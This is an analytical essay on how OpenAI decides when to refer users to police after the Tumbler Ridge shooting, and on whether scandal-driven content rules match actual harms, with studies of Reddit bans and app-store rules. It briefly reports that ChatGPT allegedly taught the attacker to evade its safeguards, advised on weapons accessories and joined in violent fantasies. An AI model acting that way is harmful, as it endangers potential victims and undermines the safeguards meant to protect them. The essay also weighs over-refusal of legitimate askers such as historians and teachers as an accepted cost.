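OpenAI described the process in three stages. Software first scans conversations for possible violations. Trained staff then read the flagged material in context, including the user's behaviour over time, and dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on. A few cases get a more thorough investigation using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts advise on the difficult ones. Users can appeal against a ban. OpenAI did not mention an appeal against a police referral, which would be hard to offer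 without warning the suspect.

OpenAI published this description days after its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The post did not mention Tumbler Ridge, but it covered the decision Altman had just apologised for. The scandal probably did more to make OpenAI publish the threshold than to make OpenAI change it.

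Better criteria help only if staff apply them. The Wall Street Journal reported on 2 May that OpenAI employees worried that violent threats were not reaching the police, according to AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026). Some of their complaints may have been about decisions made under the old criteria.

### The October rules

The case returned to the news in September, when British Columbia sued OpenAI in California and its attorney general complained that the company had refused to share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province also alleged that OpenAI had not delivered the reforms it promised (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*), although by April the company said it had at least set up the contact channel with police. Days after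 the province sued, a Mother Jones journalist reported that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards. The Canadian government said the report raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*).

On 30 October OpenAI announced new limits on what ChatGPT would say about violence, to take effect over the following weeks. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes the main ones. Teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons or security systems, even when nothing suggests violent intent. Users of every age will get less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking and even if the detail is available online. ChatGPT will not reconstruct an attack, explain how the attacker obtained weapons, or compare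 attacks closely by the harm they did. People can still ask about warning signs and the effects on victims.

ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the user's account if this happens several times. These measures add to the protections for teenagers that followed the Raine suit, including alerts to parents. OpenAI consulted Moonshot, a group that works to prevent online violence, about the alerts.

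The timing is weak evidence that Tumbler Ridge caused these rules. They came almost nine months after the killings, but about five weeks after the new lawsuit and revelations. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) does not attribute the rules to any single event, and places them in the context of growing scrutiny of how AI companies treat young users and detect threats.

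The attacker was 18 in February, so OpenAI's limits for teenagers would not have applied to her by then unless its software had underestimated her age. Under a less prominent provision, ChatGPT will become more cautious with information that could be misused when a user's recent chats show warning signs (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*). In late November a media report alleged that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on 3D-printed weapons accessories and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the shooting (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). If that is true, the provision on warning signs might have mattered more than the limits for teenagers.

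Ignoring the user's stated reason makes practical sense because anyone can claim to be a novelist. OpenAI had told the court that Adam Raine got past its warnings this way. But ChatGPT must then also refuse real novelists, historians and teachers. For teenagers, the company has deliberately accepted some over-refusal, and will withhold weapons information even when it has no reason to suspect the person asking.

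### A billion users and 100 attackers

OpenAI also disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. That total doesn't show whether the threshold is set at the right level. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 100 of whom will attack someone in the coming year. Software catches 90 of the 100. It is also extremely accurate about everyone else, and wrongly flags only one person in 100,000. That still means about 10,000 innocent people, so the share of flags that are right is

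**90 ÷ (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%**

More than 99% of the people flagged would never have attacked anyone. False alarms also complicated OpenAI's count of users in crisis, but here they far outnumber the true cases because attackers are much rarer than users in crisis.

Human review can improve this a great deal. Suppose reviewers using a strict test report 80 of the 90 attackers and 1% of the innocent people, and with a looser test they report 85 of the attackers and 3% of the innocent people.

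| Stage (hypothetical) | Future attackers | Innocent people | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by software | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Reported under the strict test | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Reported under the looser test | 85 | 300 | 22% |

A change in the threshold should be judged by the people whom only the looser test would report. Here there are 205 of them, including five attackers. If the police stopped one of those five, the change would prevent one attack for every 200 innocent people reported. Many people would accept that if the police made a phone call or a polite visit, but fewer would if armed officers broke down 200 doors.

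Real reviewers may do worse than these invented ones, because the innocent people whom software flags include writers of violent fiction, people venting after a divorce and people with frightening thoughts they would never act on. Some of their messages will look much like an attacker's. Loosening the referral test does nothing about the ten attackers whom the software missed, because they never reach a reviewer.

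However, the example may understate the share of actual referrals that are justified. Threats against a former partner are far more common than plans for a mass shooting, and the share may be larger if they make up most of OpenAI's 200 cases. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not separate threats against particular people from broader plots.

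### What happens after a referral

The best argument for the looser threshold is that the police can find out things OpenAI can't. They may know that a person owns guns or that a neighbour has complained, so OpenAI does not need to be sure before it reports someone. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT that he would wait for his former girlfriend outside her gym and shoot her if she rejected him. He had bought three guns and was calling and texting her repeatedly. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he pleaded guilty to charges that included aggravated stalking. However, his messages named a target, a place and a method, so OpenAI might have reported him under the old threshold too.

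A case from Brazil is harder to assess. OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer who had spent about two months discussing plans with ChatGPT to kill his eight-year-old son, and the FBI alerted the Brazilian authorities. Police arrested him on 19 June 2026, a day before they believed he meant to act. They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose, and the officer in charge said everything the company had reported proved true. The man denies he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. He spent 54 days in custody and had not been charged by 20 September, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a BBC report.

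Rijo reports that his lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies matter because they can encourage someone to go further, or show that both sides were treating the exchange as fiction. The experts in Diniz (2026), *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, also stressed the need to examine whole conversations before using them as evidence.

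Nobody can know whether the farmer would have killed his son. A referral that prevents an attack can look much like a false alarm. OpenAI linked to this case to support its claim that its referrals were disrupting violent plots, but the farmer was arrested in June, so he can't be one of the 200 people it reported from July to September.

Police intervention can also do harm. In April 2026 an armed French police unit arrested a man in Strasbourg who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Particle News reported that the police found no weapon, that prosecutors dropped the case, and that he was then committed to a hospital for psychiatric problems. The police reportedly acted on a tip from the FBI, and it is unclear whether OpenAI was involved. In 2025 American police shot dead Alex Taylor, a man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder who had become attached to a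 character that ChatGPT played for him. OECD's *Fatal Police Shooting After AI-Driven Psychosis Involving ChatGPT* (2025) does not attribute the police's presence to a referral, but his death is still relevant because many of the people reported under a looser test will be mentally ill, and an armed response is most dangerous for them.

The privacy objection applies to many more people than those reported to the police. To find a few hundred cases, OpenAI has to scan everyone's conversations and have staff read thousands of them. People with violent thoughts may stop confiding in ChatGPT if they might be reported, including people it could have persuaded to get help. Determined attackers may keep their plans off ChatGPT, which would make detection worse over time. O'Leary acknowledged that referrals involve a conflict between privacy and public safety but did not explain how OpenAI weighs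 them.

Eby argued that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no apparent consequences for missing them. Taylor Owen of McGill University, who advises the Canadian government on online safety, told Osman that regulation should ensure compliance, and that threatening regulation to encourage voluntary changes was the wrong approach. A law could set one threshold for every company and give people a way to challenge a report. But legislators writing it soon after a massacre might set the threshold too low, since the people wrongly reported would be scattered and mostly unknown to the public.

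### What the first report would need

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and an update every six months. To judge the referral rule, outsiders would need at least these figures:

- Referrals in each quarter, by country and type of threat, going back to before OpenAI loosened its criteria.
- The number of accounts that software flagged and staff reviewed, and how many referrals met only the looser test.
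- What the police did and found, including cases where they took no action or someone was hurt.
- Known attackers who had used ChatGPT and whom OpenAI had not reported.
- Conversations ended, accounts paused, successful appeals, and adults wrongly placed under the rules for teenagers.

The police may not tell OpenAI what came of a referral, so the third item would need their cooperation. A company has most reason to leave out the fourth, but without it nobody can estimate how many dangerous people the system misses. OpenAI has committed to sharing "relevant data" and anonymised examples. Rijo points out that it has not promised referral counts by country, the number of bans or the error rate of its age estimates, and that the company will decide which findings are meaningful enough to share.

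## Does public attention fall on the largest harms?

Nobody has a full count of the harms from social platforms or chatbots, so the clearest evidence on whether the largest harms get the most attention comes from public health. Governments count deaths by cause, and researchers can compare those counts with the number of news articles about each cause.

### Coverage and causes of death

In 1979, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared how many people died from various causes with how often two American newspapers on opposite coasts covered those causes. They sampled alternate months over a year. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the main results. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, yet homicide got about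 three times as many articles, or roughly 300 times the coverage per death. Both papers rarely mentioned deaths from diabetes or emphysema.

News coverage of deaths in the United States still doesn't match what kills people. *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Our World in Data, 2025) compared 15 causes of death in the country in 2023 with mentions of them in The New York Times, The Washington Post and Fox News's website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but got 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism got more than half. In the Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people that year, the ratio was over 18,000. The three outlets covered much the same causes despite their different politics.

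The figure for terrorism probably overstates the mismatch, because Our World in Data counted only terrorism deaths in the United States, while many of the articles may have concerned attacks abroad, such as Hamas's attack on Israel that October. But a larger study by Calvin Isch, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, also found a mismatch. Gardiner and Allan report in *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death* that he searched 823,406 articles from 1999 to 2020 and found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, but 36 for every death from terrorism.

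Isch also found that articles on chronic diseases mostly suggested changes in personal behaviour, while those on sensational risks concentrated on policy. If coverage of online harms follows the same pattern, a shocking video will lead to demands for a new rule, and a common fraud will lead to tips on how to spot it.

*Comparing frequency of online news coverage, worldwide mortality, and perceived risk* reached a more favourable result, finding that online coverage of particular diseases and injuries was correlated with the number of people they killed worldwide. This is compatible with the less favourable findings, because coverage can tend to rise with deaths and still be far out of proportion for a few causes. The number of deaths also isn't the only sensible guide to coverage, since a murder has a culprit and its victim is usually younger than someone who dies of heart disease.

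It is less clear that skewed coverage misleads readers. In the original research, people's guesses about how many Americans died of each cause matched newspaper coverage fairly closely, with a correlation of about 0.7. Pachur (2024) reanalysed those guesses alongside two later datasets from Germany and Switzerland in *The perception of dramatic risks*. Coverage favoured dramatic deaths in all three, but only the American participants of the 1970s showed the same bias in their guesses. Pachur's further analyses suggest that people base their judgments on deaths among people they know rather than on the media.

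Friedman (2014) surveyed 3,000 Americans and argues that their priorities reflect value judgments about which victims deserve more protection and where government should step in. Someone can know that terrorism kills fewer people than traffic and still want more money spent on stopping it. The press may therefore influence companies' actions more than the public's beliefs. An executive who fears a bad headline will react to it even if most readers know the problem is rare.

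### How alarm grows

An economist and a legal scholar, Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how concern about a danger can outgrow the evidence. They call the process an availability cascade:

1. A striking event gives people a vivid example. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a habit that psychologists call the availability heuristic.
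2. People with little information of their own adopt the belief that others seem to hold.
3. People with doubts keep quiet, or join in, to avoid looking callous or stupid.
4. Each new expression of alarm makes the danger easier to recall, while the doubters' silence makes their reasons harder to find. More people then join, and the process repeats.

Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a buried chemical dump, which became national news in 1978. Suppose two residents say that the dump is causing cancer. A third isn't convinced but agrees with them so as not to seem heartless. A fourth hears the same claim from all three and becomes alarmed, though she might have felt safe if the third had been honest.

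A cascade can happen without anyone lying about the facts or behaving foolishly. But some people try to start one, out of self-interest or conviction, and Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs. The newspapers that kept finding extremist videos on YouTube in 2017 may have been among them.

The third step may matter most inside a company. Kuran and Sunstein describe an official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless but sounds worried anyway, in case the public later decides it was dangerous. A platform's policy manager is in much the same position during a scandal. If she says the problem is rare and the proposed rule is a mistake, her colleagues may hold it against her after the next incident. Supporting the rule carries little risk for her. This is an inference from the theory, and nobody appears to have tested it on content rules.

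Kuran and Sunstein think the campaigns behind cascades often do good by forcing a debate on a neglected problem. They note that a cascade can also hide a serious danger when the people who raise it look foolish. Their remedies include more insulation of civil servants from public pressure, peer review of risk estimates and a public database of risks. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, object that regulating a risk also endorses one side in a dispute about values, and that expert cost-benefit analysis leaves this dispute out. That objection applies strongly to speech. A rule against racial slurs can express who belongs on a site as well as prevent injury, so counting injuries wouldn't settle whether to have it.

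### Measuring four online harms

Researchers have compared media coverage of causes of death with the number of deaths from each, but nobody appears to have made a similar comparison for online harms. One obstacle is that the available measures of those harms use different units.

| Harm | Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 15 billion scam ads a day on Meta's platforms (2024) | Times a user saw an ad | Most views cost the viewer nothing |
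| Child sexual exploitation | 20.5 million reports to the US clearinghouse (2024) | Reports, nearly all from companies | Duplicates, and abuse in messages that companies can't scan |
| Election deepfakes | Under 1% of fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms in major elections (2024) | Share of fact-checkers' ratings | Misses unchecked fakes and any effect on votes |
| Hate speech | 3 in 10,000 views on Facebook (third quarter of 2021) | Share of views | A worldwide average, using the company's own definition |

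The fraud figure comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters described in November 2025, in a series reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The 15 billion ads showed clear signs of fraud and earned Meta about $7 billion a year. Late in 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate ads, but did not give a corrected figure.

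The documents don't give the share of ad views that led to a loss or the average amount lost. If one view in a million led someone to lose $100, the ads would cost users about $550 million a year. At one view in 100,000, the loss would be $5.5 billion. Other evidence suggests that the harm is large. Meta's safety staff estimated in May 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. People there reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud of every kind in 2024, and many victims never report their losses.

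Yet in 2022 Meta classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem that caused a bad user experience. It told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and big brands, because those scams might upset public figures and advertisers. Staff estimated in 2023 that ordinary users were sending about 100,000 valid reports of fraudulent messages a week, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them.

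The written rules were also too narrow. Police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams in 2024, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its policies. The rest, which included fake concert tickets and job offers from impostors, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". In November 2025 a Reuters reporter bought ads asking whether users wanted to earn 10% a week on their money. More than 20,000 people saw them, and Meta's AI tools offered to write more enticing versions.

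After the reports, the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, and Rhode Island sued in October 2026, accusing the company of helping to create scam ads and profiting from them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). But the European Commission had opened its investigation in April 2024, a year and a half before Reuters published. On 3 December 2026, it reached a preliminary finding that Meta had probably broken EU law and said the company's assessment of the risk had barely changed over four annual reports (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission*).

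Child sexual exploitation has attracted far more condemnation, but its main measure is hard to interpret. That measure is the number of reports of suspected abuse that companies send to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse. Reports fell by 43%, from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, but this overstates any decline in abuse. The centre had begun to let companies combine reports about the same viral material, and the 2024 reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents. Meta had also begun to encrypt Messenger by default, which prevents it from scanning those messages for abuse.

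The number of reports is also a poor measure of the number of children involved. Facebook found that copies of six videos made up more than half of the material it reported over two months in late 2020. Reports connected with generative AI rose from 67,000 in 2024 to more than a million in 2025, mostly because Amazon had found suspected abuse images in data it collected to train models. Still, public attention does fall on a serious harm in this case, because some reports lead police to children who are being abused now, and no plausible correction to the counts would make the harm small.

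Election deepfakes caused alarm before there were many cases to count. In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI. The same month, a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. In February, 20 technology companies signed an agreement to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections.

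After the 2024 elections, Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes that Wired catalogued and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Both counts might have missed convincing fakes. Precautions may also have kept the numbers down. ChatGPT, for example, refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates in the month before the vote. Fears about election deepfakes were probably exaggerated for 2024, but the tools have improved a great deal since.

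Hate speech has the most systematic measure of the four, because Facebook takes it from a sample of views rather than from complaints. But a worldwide average can hide a local disaster. Suppose a country has 1% of Facebook's users, who see as many posts as anyone else, and hate speech there rises from nothing to 1% of everything they see. The worldwide share would go up by only

**0.01 × 0.01 = 1 view in 10,000**

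### Myanmar

Myanmar had about 1% of Facebook's users in 2018. Researchers and activists had warned the company since 2013 that people there were using it to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In July 2014 a false accusation of rape spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people. Reuters later reported that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts in early 2015.

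In August 2017, after attacks by Rohingya militants, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. In 2018, a fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council called 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate and said senior generals should be investigated for genocide. The mission called Facebook a "useful instrument" for those spreading hate, in a country where most users regarded Facebook as the internet, and described the company's response as slow and ineffective.

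Facebook banned 20 people and organisations in Myanmar, including the army's commander-in-chief, on the day in August 2018 when the UN fact-finding mission announced its main findings. That November it published a review it had commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility. The review concluded that Facebook had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence offline, and the company agreed. By the end of the year it had about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers.

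No one knows how much of the violence Facebook caused. Myanmar's army had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before the country had Facebook. The UN mission asked for an independent study and regretted that the company had not given it figures on hate speech in Myanmar. But after about two years of warnings, Facebook had only two Burmese-speaking reviewers. In 2018 it drew international condemnation, and by the end of that year it had about 100. The scandal drew attention to a serious harm, but only after people had died.

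### Why incident databases can't settle the matter

Existing lists of AI incidents are largely records of attention, so they are not a good way to compare attention with harm. Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a published report of harm or near harm involving an AI system. Its editors decide whether the report qualifies and whether it describes a new incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that does much of this automatically, using software that searches the news, groups articles about the same event and summarises them.

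The OECD's monitor also covers Meta's scam ads. OECD's *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025) lists them as an AI incident because automated systems decided which ads to block. The entry counts as one incident, dated to the day the Reuters story appeared. Billions of ad views a day over several years therefore add the same amount to the monitor's total as a single offensive chatbot reply might.

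An event enters such a database only if someone notices the harm, connects it with AI and tells a reporter who publishes the story. Suppose faulty software wrongly cuts off 1,000 people's benefits, and chatbots give another 1,000 people equally damaging advice in shocking conversations. If reporters cover one in 500 of the benefit cases and one in ten of the conversations, the database will hold two benefit cases and 100 chatbot cases.

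In a 2025 paper, Kevin Paeth and other editors of the AI Incident Database reviewed more than 750 incidents and acknowledged one limit of the database, that some harms are hard to divide into separate events. Neither they nor Richards and colleagues, who analysed the same database, estimated how many incidents never reach the press.

Researchers could estimate how many cases the press misses by comparing its reports with a second source, such as hospital records. Suppose hospitals find 50 cases of a certain harm, the press has reported 100, and five appear on both lists. The press has reported 10% of the hospital cases, which suggests that its 100 cases are also about 10% of the total, or about 1,000 cases in all. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other, so comparing two databases that both depend on newspapers would greatly overstate the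 share of cases the press reports. Danish doctors have searched psychiatric records for harm from chatbots, but nobody appears to have used a source like that to correct an incident database.

### What scandals can reveal

People who defend scandals as a guide to harm can reply that company statistics measure harm poorly, since companies choose what to count and publish. They can also argue that counts of past harm understate the risk of rare disasters.

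Meta's scam ads support the complaint about statistics. The public learned of the company's estimates of the problem's scale only through a leak. Meta also improved the figures that outsiders could see. In 2024, when Japanese regulators were checking for scams by searching Meta's public ad library, its staff found out which names and keywords people searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams that came up. Internal documents described this as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams. The deletions did remove real scams, and Stone denied that they were misleading, but they made scams rarer in the regulators' search results than on the platform as a whole. Japan did not adopt the identity checks for advertisers that Meta had feared.

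Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, exposed a similar gap in 2021. Facebook had publicised that, of the hate speech it removed, its software found about 97% before any user complained. Documents she disclosed included an internal estimate that the company might be acting on as little as 3–5% of hate speech. Both figures can be right. If users write 10,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 400, including 388 that its software found first, the software found 97% of the removed posts, but 96% of the hateful posts are still there.

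Scandals over a single output usually reveal much less. The public learned from Gemini's pictures that Google had made a mistake, but not how many people such a mistake harms. The most informative disclosures came from internal documents, and whether those become public depends on luck. Attention has fallen on Meta partly because its documents leaked and nobody has leaked comparable fraud estimates from TikTok.

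The point about rare disasters is mathematically sound. Suppose some disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill 100,000 people. Its expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, but the chance that ten years pass without it is

**0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%**

A count of deaths over those ten years would probably be zero, and anyone who relied on it would ignore the danger.

Including a rare disaster makes the mismatch for terrorism about nine times smaller. The attacks of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. Averaged over 2001 to 2023, they add about 130 deaths a year to the 16 that Our World in Data counted for 2023. On that basis, terrorism's share of the Times' coverage was about 2,000 times its share of deaths, instead of 18,000 times. The mismatch is still enormous, though someone who expects a terrorist to use a biological weapon could justify more coverage.

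For AI, the past is an even weaker guide, because the record is short and companies keep releasing more capable models. That is a good reason to test models and investigate near misses, but a weaker reason to rely on headlines, because reporters mostly cover what has already happened. In Myanmar, the useful early warnings came from people who knew the country, years before most foreign newspapers took an interest. An embarrassing failure can still expose a dangerous fault before it injures anyone, as when Grok's antisemitic posts led xAI to find instructions it had not meant to use.

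### Attention against harm

| | Large harm | Small harm, or none shown |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy attention | Child sexual exploitation; incitement in Myanmar in 2018 (Facebook's share uncertain); Grok's sexualised pictures (number of victims uncertain); suicides of chatbot users (chatbots' effect uncertain) | Gemini's historical pictures; election deepfakes in 2024 (uncertain) |
| Little attention | Scam ads before the Reuters reports (total losses uncertain); incitement in Myanmar before 2017 (Facebook's share uncertain) | Most spam and copied videos |

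The rows are based on judgment, since nobody has counted the articles about each harm. For example, newspapers often wrote about scams before November 2025, but they seldom treated them as a scandal about Meta. Some entries could also change columns. OpenAI's estimates of users in distress don't show whether ChatGPT made them better or worse. A good study of chatbots and suicide could move that entry or confirm its place.

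The cell for large harms with little attention is almost certainly the least complete, because a harm that companies have never measured and reporters have never noticed can't appear in the table. Scam ads and Myanmar are there because journalists and investigators eventually publicised them.

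## Do rules written after scandals reduce harm, and what do they cost?

Scandals tend to break when a problem is unusually bad, so the problem often shrinks afterwards whatever the company does. Suppose a junction averages two accidents a year but has five in one year. The town puts up a traffic light, and the next year there are two. The light seems to have prevented three accidents, but the town should have expected about two without it.

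A fair test of a content rule therefore needs a measure of the harm from well before the rule, and not only from the month of the scandal. It also needs a comparison group that the rule did not affect, and a check on whether the harm moved somewhere else. Suppose abusive posts on one site fall from 100 a day to 60 after a new rule, while on a similar site without the rule they fall from 100 to 80. The effect of the rule is

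**(100 − 60) − (100 − 80) = 20 posts a day**

Researchers use a method called difference-in-differences to compare the changes on two sites, one with the rule and one without. It works only if the two sites would have changed in the same way without the rule. If the rule removed 20 posts from one site but 15 of them now appear on a third, it has prevented only five.

Companies seldom make it easy to test whether a rule reduces harm, because they usually apply a new rule to everyone at once and keep the data to themselves. Reddit is the best-studied exception, because anyone could download its public posts.

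### Reddit's bans

Reddit began enforcing an anti-harassment policy in May 2015, after what *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021) describes as years of controversy over its hands-off approach. In June it closed r/fatpeoplehate, a forum with more than 150,000 subscribers where people posted pictures of overweight people for ridicule. It closed r/CoonTown, a racist forum with more than 20,000 subscribers, in August, and only after criticism from mainstream news outlets, according to *Reddit and the Fourth Estate* (Habib and Nithyanand, 2021).

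In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues followed the 22,211 people who had posted at least five times in r/fatpeoplehate and the 3,347 who had done so in r/CoonTown. They matched each person with someone who used similar forums that Reddit had left open and whose account was about as old, active and popular. To measure hate speech, they used software to find the 100 words most distinctive of each banned forum, then kept only those that people mostly used hatefully, which left 18 words for r/fatpeoplehate and 23 for r/CoonTown.

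After the bans, the gap in the use of hateful words between the forums' users and their matches shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for r/CoonTown. With the longer, unfiltered lists, the drops were 82% and 59%. About 21% of r/fatpeoplehate's users also stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of their matches. The users who stayed moved into hundreds of other forums, but neither they nor those forums' existing users began using significantly more hateful words there.

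The bans worked for Reddit, but the researchers doubt they made the internet as a whole any safer, because many users regrouped on Voat, a rival site with looser rules, and carried on as before. At least 1,536 people from r/fatpeoplehate used exactly the same name there.

The drop on Reddit is also less impressive than it looks because the earlier work counted posts inside the banned forums, as Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) point out in *Can hate speech be banned online?*. Suppose someone writes eight hateful comments a week in a forum and two elsewhere. Closing the forum cuts the total by 80% even if that person's behaviour elsewhere stays the same. Removing those eight comments from Reddit has some value, but the ban has not changed how the person talks elsewhere.

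Di Lizia and Shevchenko studied a larger ban. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, moderators of some of Reddit's biggest forums demanded action against racist forums. Reddit banned hateful content and closed about 2,000 forums the same day, without suspending their users. The researchers compared 189,000 people who had commented in the 112 largest closed forums with other users, before and after the ban. After the ban, those commenters used about 20% fewer slurs in the forums that remained open. The drop held when the researchers compared comments within the same discussion, so it did not come just from people moving to politer discussions.

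People from the banned forums left Reddit no faster than anyone else, and the heaviest users of those forums commented 5–10% more in the rest of Reddit, depending on the estimate. However, slurs fell about as much among people who had barely used the banned forums as among those who had spent most of their time there. If losing a forum caused the change, the second group should have changed more. Some people may have been reacting to the new sitewide rule, which Reddit introduced the same day. Counting slurs also misses hatred expressed in other words, which people have a reason to switch to once a company starts watching for slurs.

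The 20% effect is modest but real, and it followed a rule that Reddit wrote under public pressure. Habib and Nithyanand also found that Reddit's sanctions worked no worse after bad press. A scandal can make a company act late or on the wrong forum, but the action can still help.

### When a community leaves altogether

A banned community can also set up its own site, where no outside company moderates it. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two that did. Reddit banned r/Incels, a misogynistic forum for men who blamed women for their loneliness, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most users from posting in r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. Leaders of both groups had already discussed moving, and they led their members to new websites.

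The researchers compared more than six million posts from the 120 days before each move and the 120 days after it. Daily posts fell by 55% for The_Donald and 73% for Incels, and fewer newcomers joined. Those who moved posted more per person than the old forum's average, but mainly because the most dedicated members were the ones who moved. Among 8,651 people whose usernames appeared on both the old and new Donald sites, the typical person posted a little over half as much as before.

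But The_Donald's users became nastier. Among posts that mentioned the group's favourite targets, such as Democrats and communists, the share that Google's Perspective software rated as highly toxic rose from about 2.1% to 3.0%, or by 42%. For Incels there was no significant change. A rough calculation combines the two effects. If the share of toxic posts rose by 42% throughout the site while the number of posts fell by 55%, the number of toxic posts became

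**0.45 × 1.42 ≈ 0.64**

of what it had been, a fall of about a third. Whether that is an improvement depends on what one fears. Fewer people see the abuse, and fewer newcomers meet the group by accident. A smaller and angrier group could still be more dangerous, and a count of posts can't settle that. Some users of the new Donald site discussed storming the US Capitol before the attack of January 2021, six months after the study's data end, though nobody can say what they would have done on Reddit.

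The study also measures only before and after, with no comparison group, so outside events can easily distort its results. The 2020 protests, for example, sharply increased activity on the Donald site in late May.

### A rule that hardly anyone noticed

The strongest test of a content rule examines one that no scandal seems to have prompted. Google had long required Android apps to remove threats of violence. On 27 July 2022 it tightened its rules on how apps treat tragedies and other sensitive events. McRae (2025), in *Vertical Governance of Online Speech*, searched for press coverage of the change and found none.

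Three social networks popular with the American right differed in their standing with Google's app store that day. Gettr was already in the store and could be removed. Truth Social, Trump's network, was trying to get in. Gab had been out since 2017 and had no prospect of returning, so it had no reason to change to meet Google's terms. McRae collected 28 million posts by 62,000 users and scored each for threatening language.

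His design measures the change in posts from before to after the rule, then compares that change between users who had been threatening and users who had not, and then compares the resulting gap on the two exposed networks with the gap on Gab. This cancels out a political event that made everybody angrier, as well as a general tendency for the angriest users to calm down. For a user whose earlier posts were one standard deviation more threatening than average, threat scores fell by an extra 44% of the network's earlier average on Gettr and 26% on Truth Social, compared with Gab. The drop began within a week and lasted until the data ended in December 2024.

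McRae also checked whether users took their threats to another platform. About 2,500 people had accounts under the same name on Gettr and Gab, and they did not become more threatening on Gab. By contrast, work he reviews found that a well-publicised tightening of Twitter's hate speech rules pushed some of the abuse to Parler, another right-wing network.

There is little evidence that quiet rules work better than loud ones by giving nobody a cause to rally around. Google's change was quieter than Reddit's bans, but it also closed no communities, and Google could cut a network off from nearly half of American smartphones. Any of these could explain why users stayed.

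The change also reduced speech that was mostly lawful, though much of it was false. Users who had often written about election fraud, vaccines or the Capitol attack wrote about them less on Gettr and Truth Social, with no similar sudden drop on Gab. The decline occurred even among people who made no threats. A network that could lose its place in an app store has a strong incentive to remove more than the rule requires, and the people whose posts disappear may never learn why.

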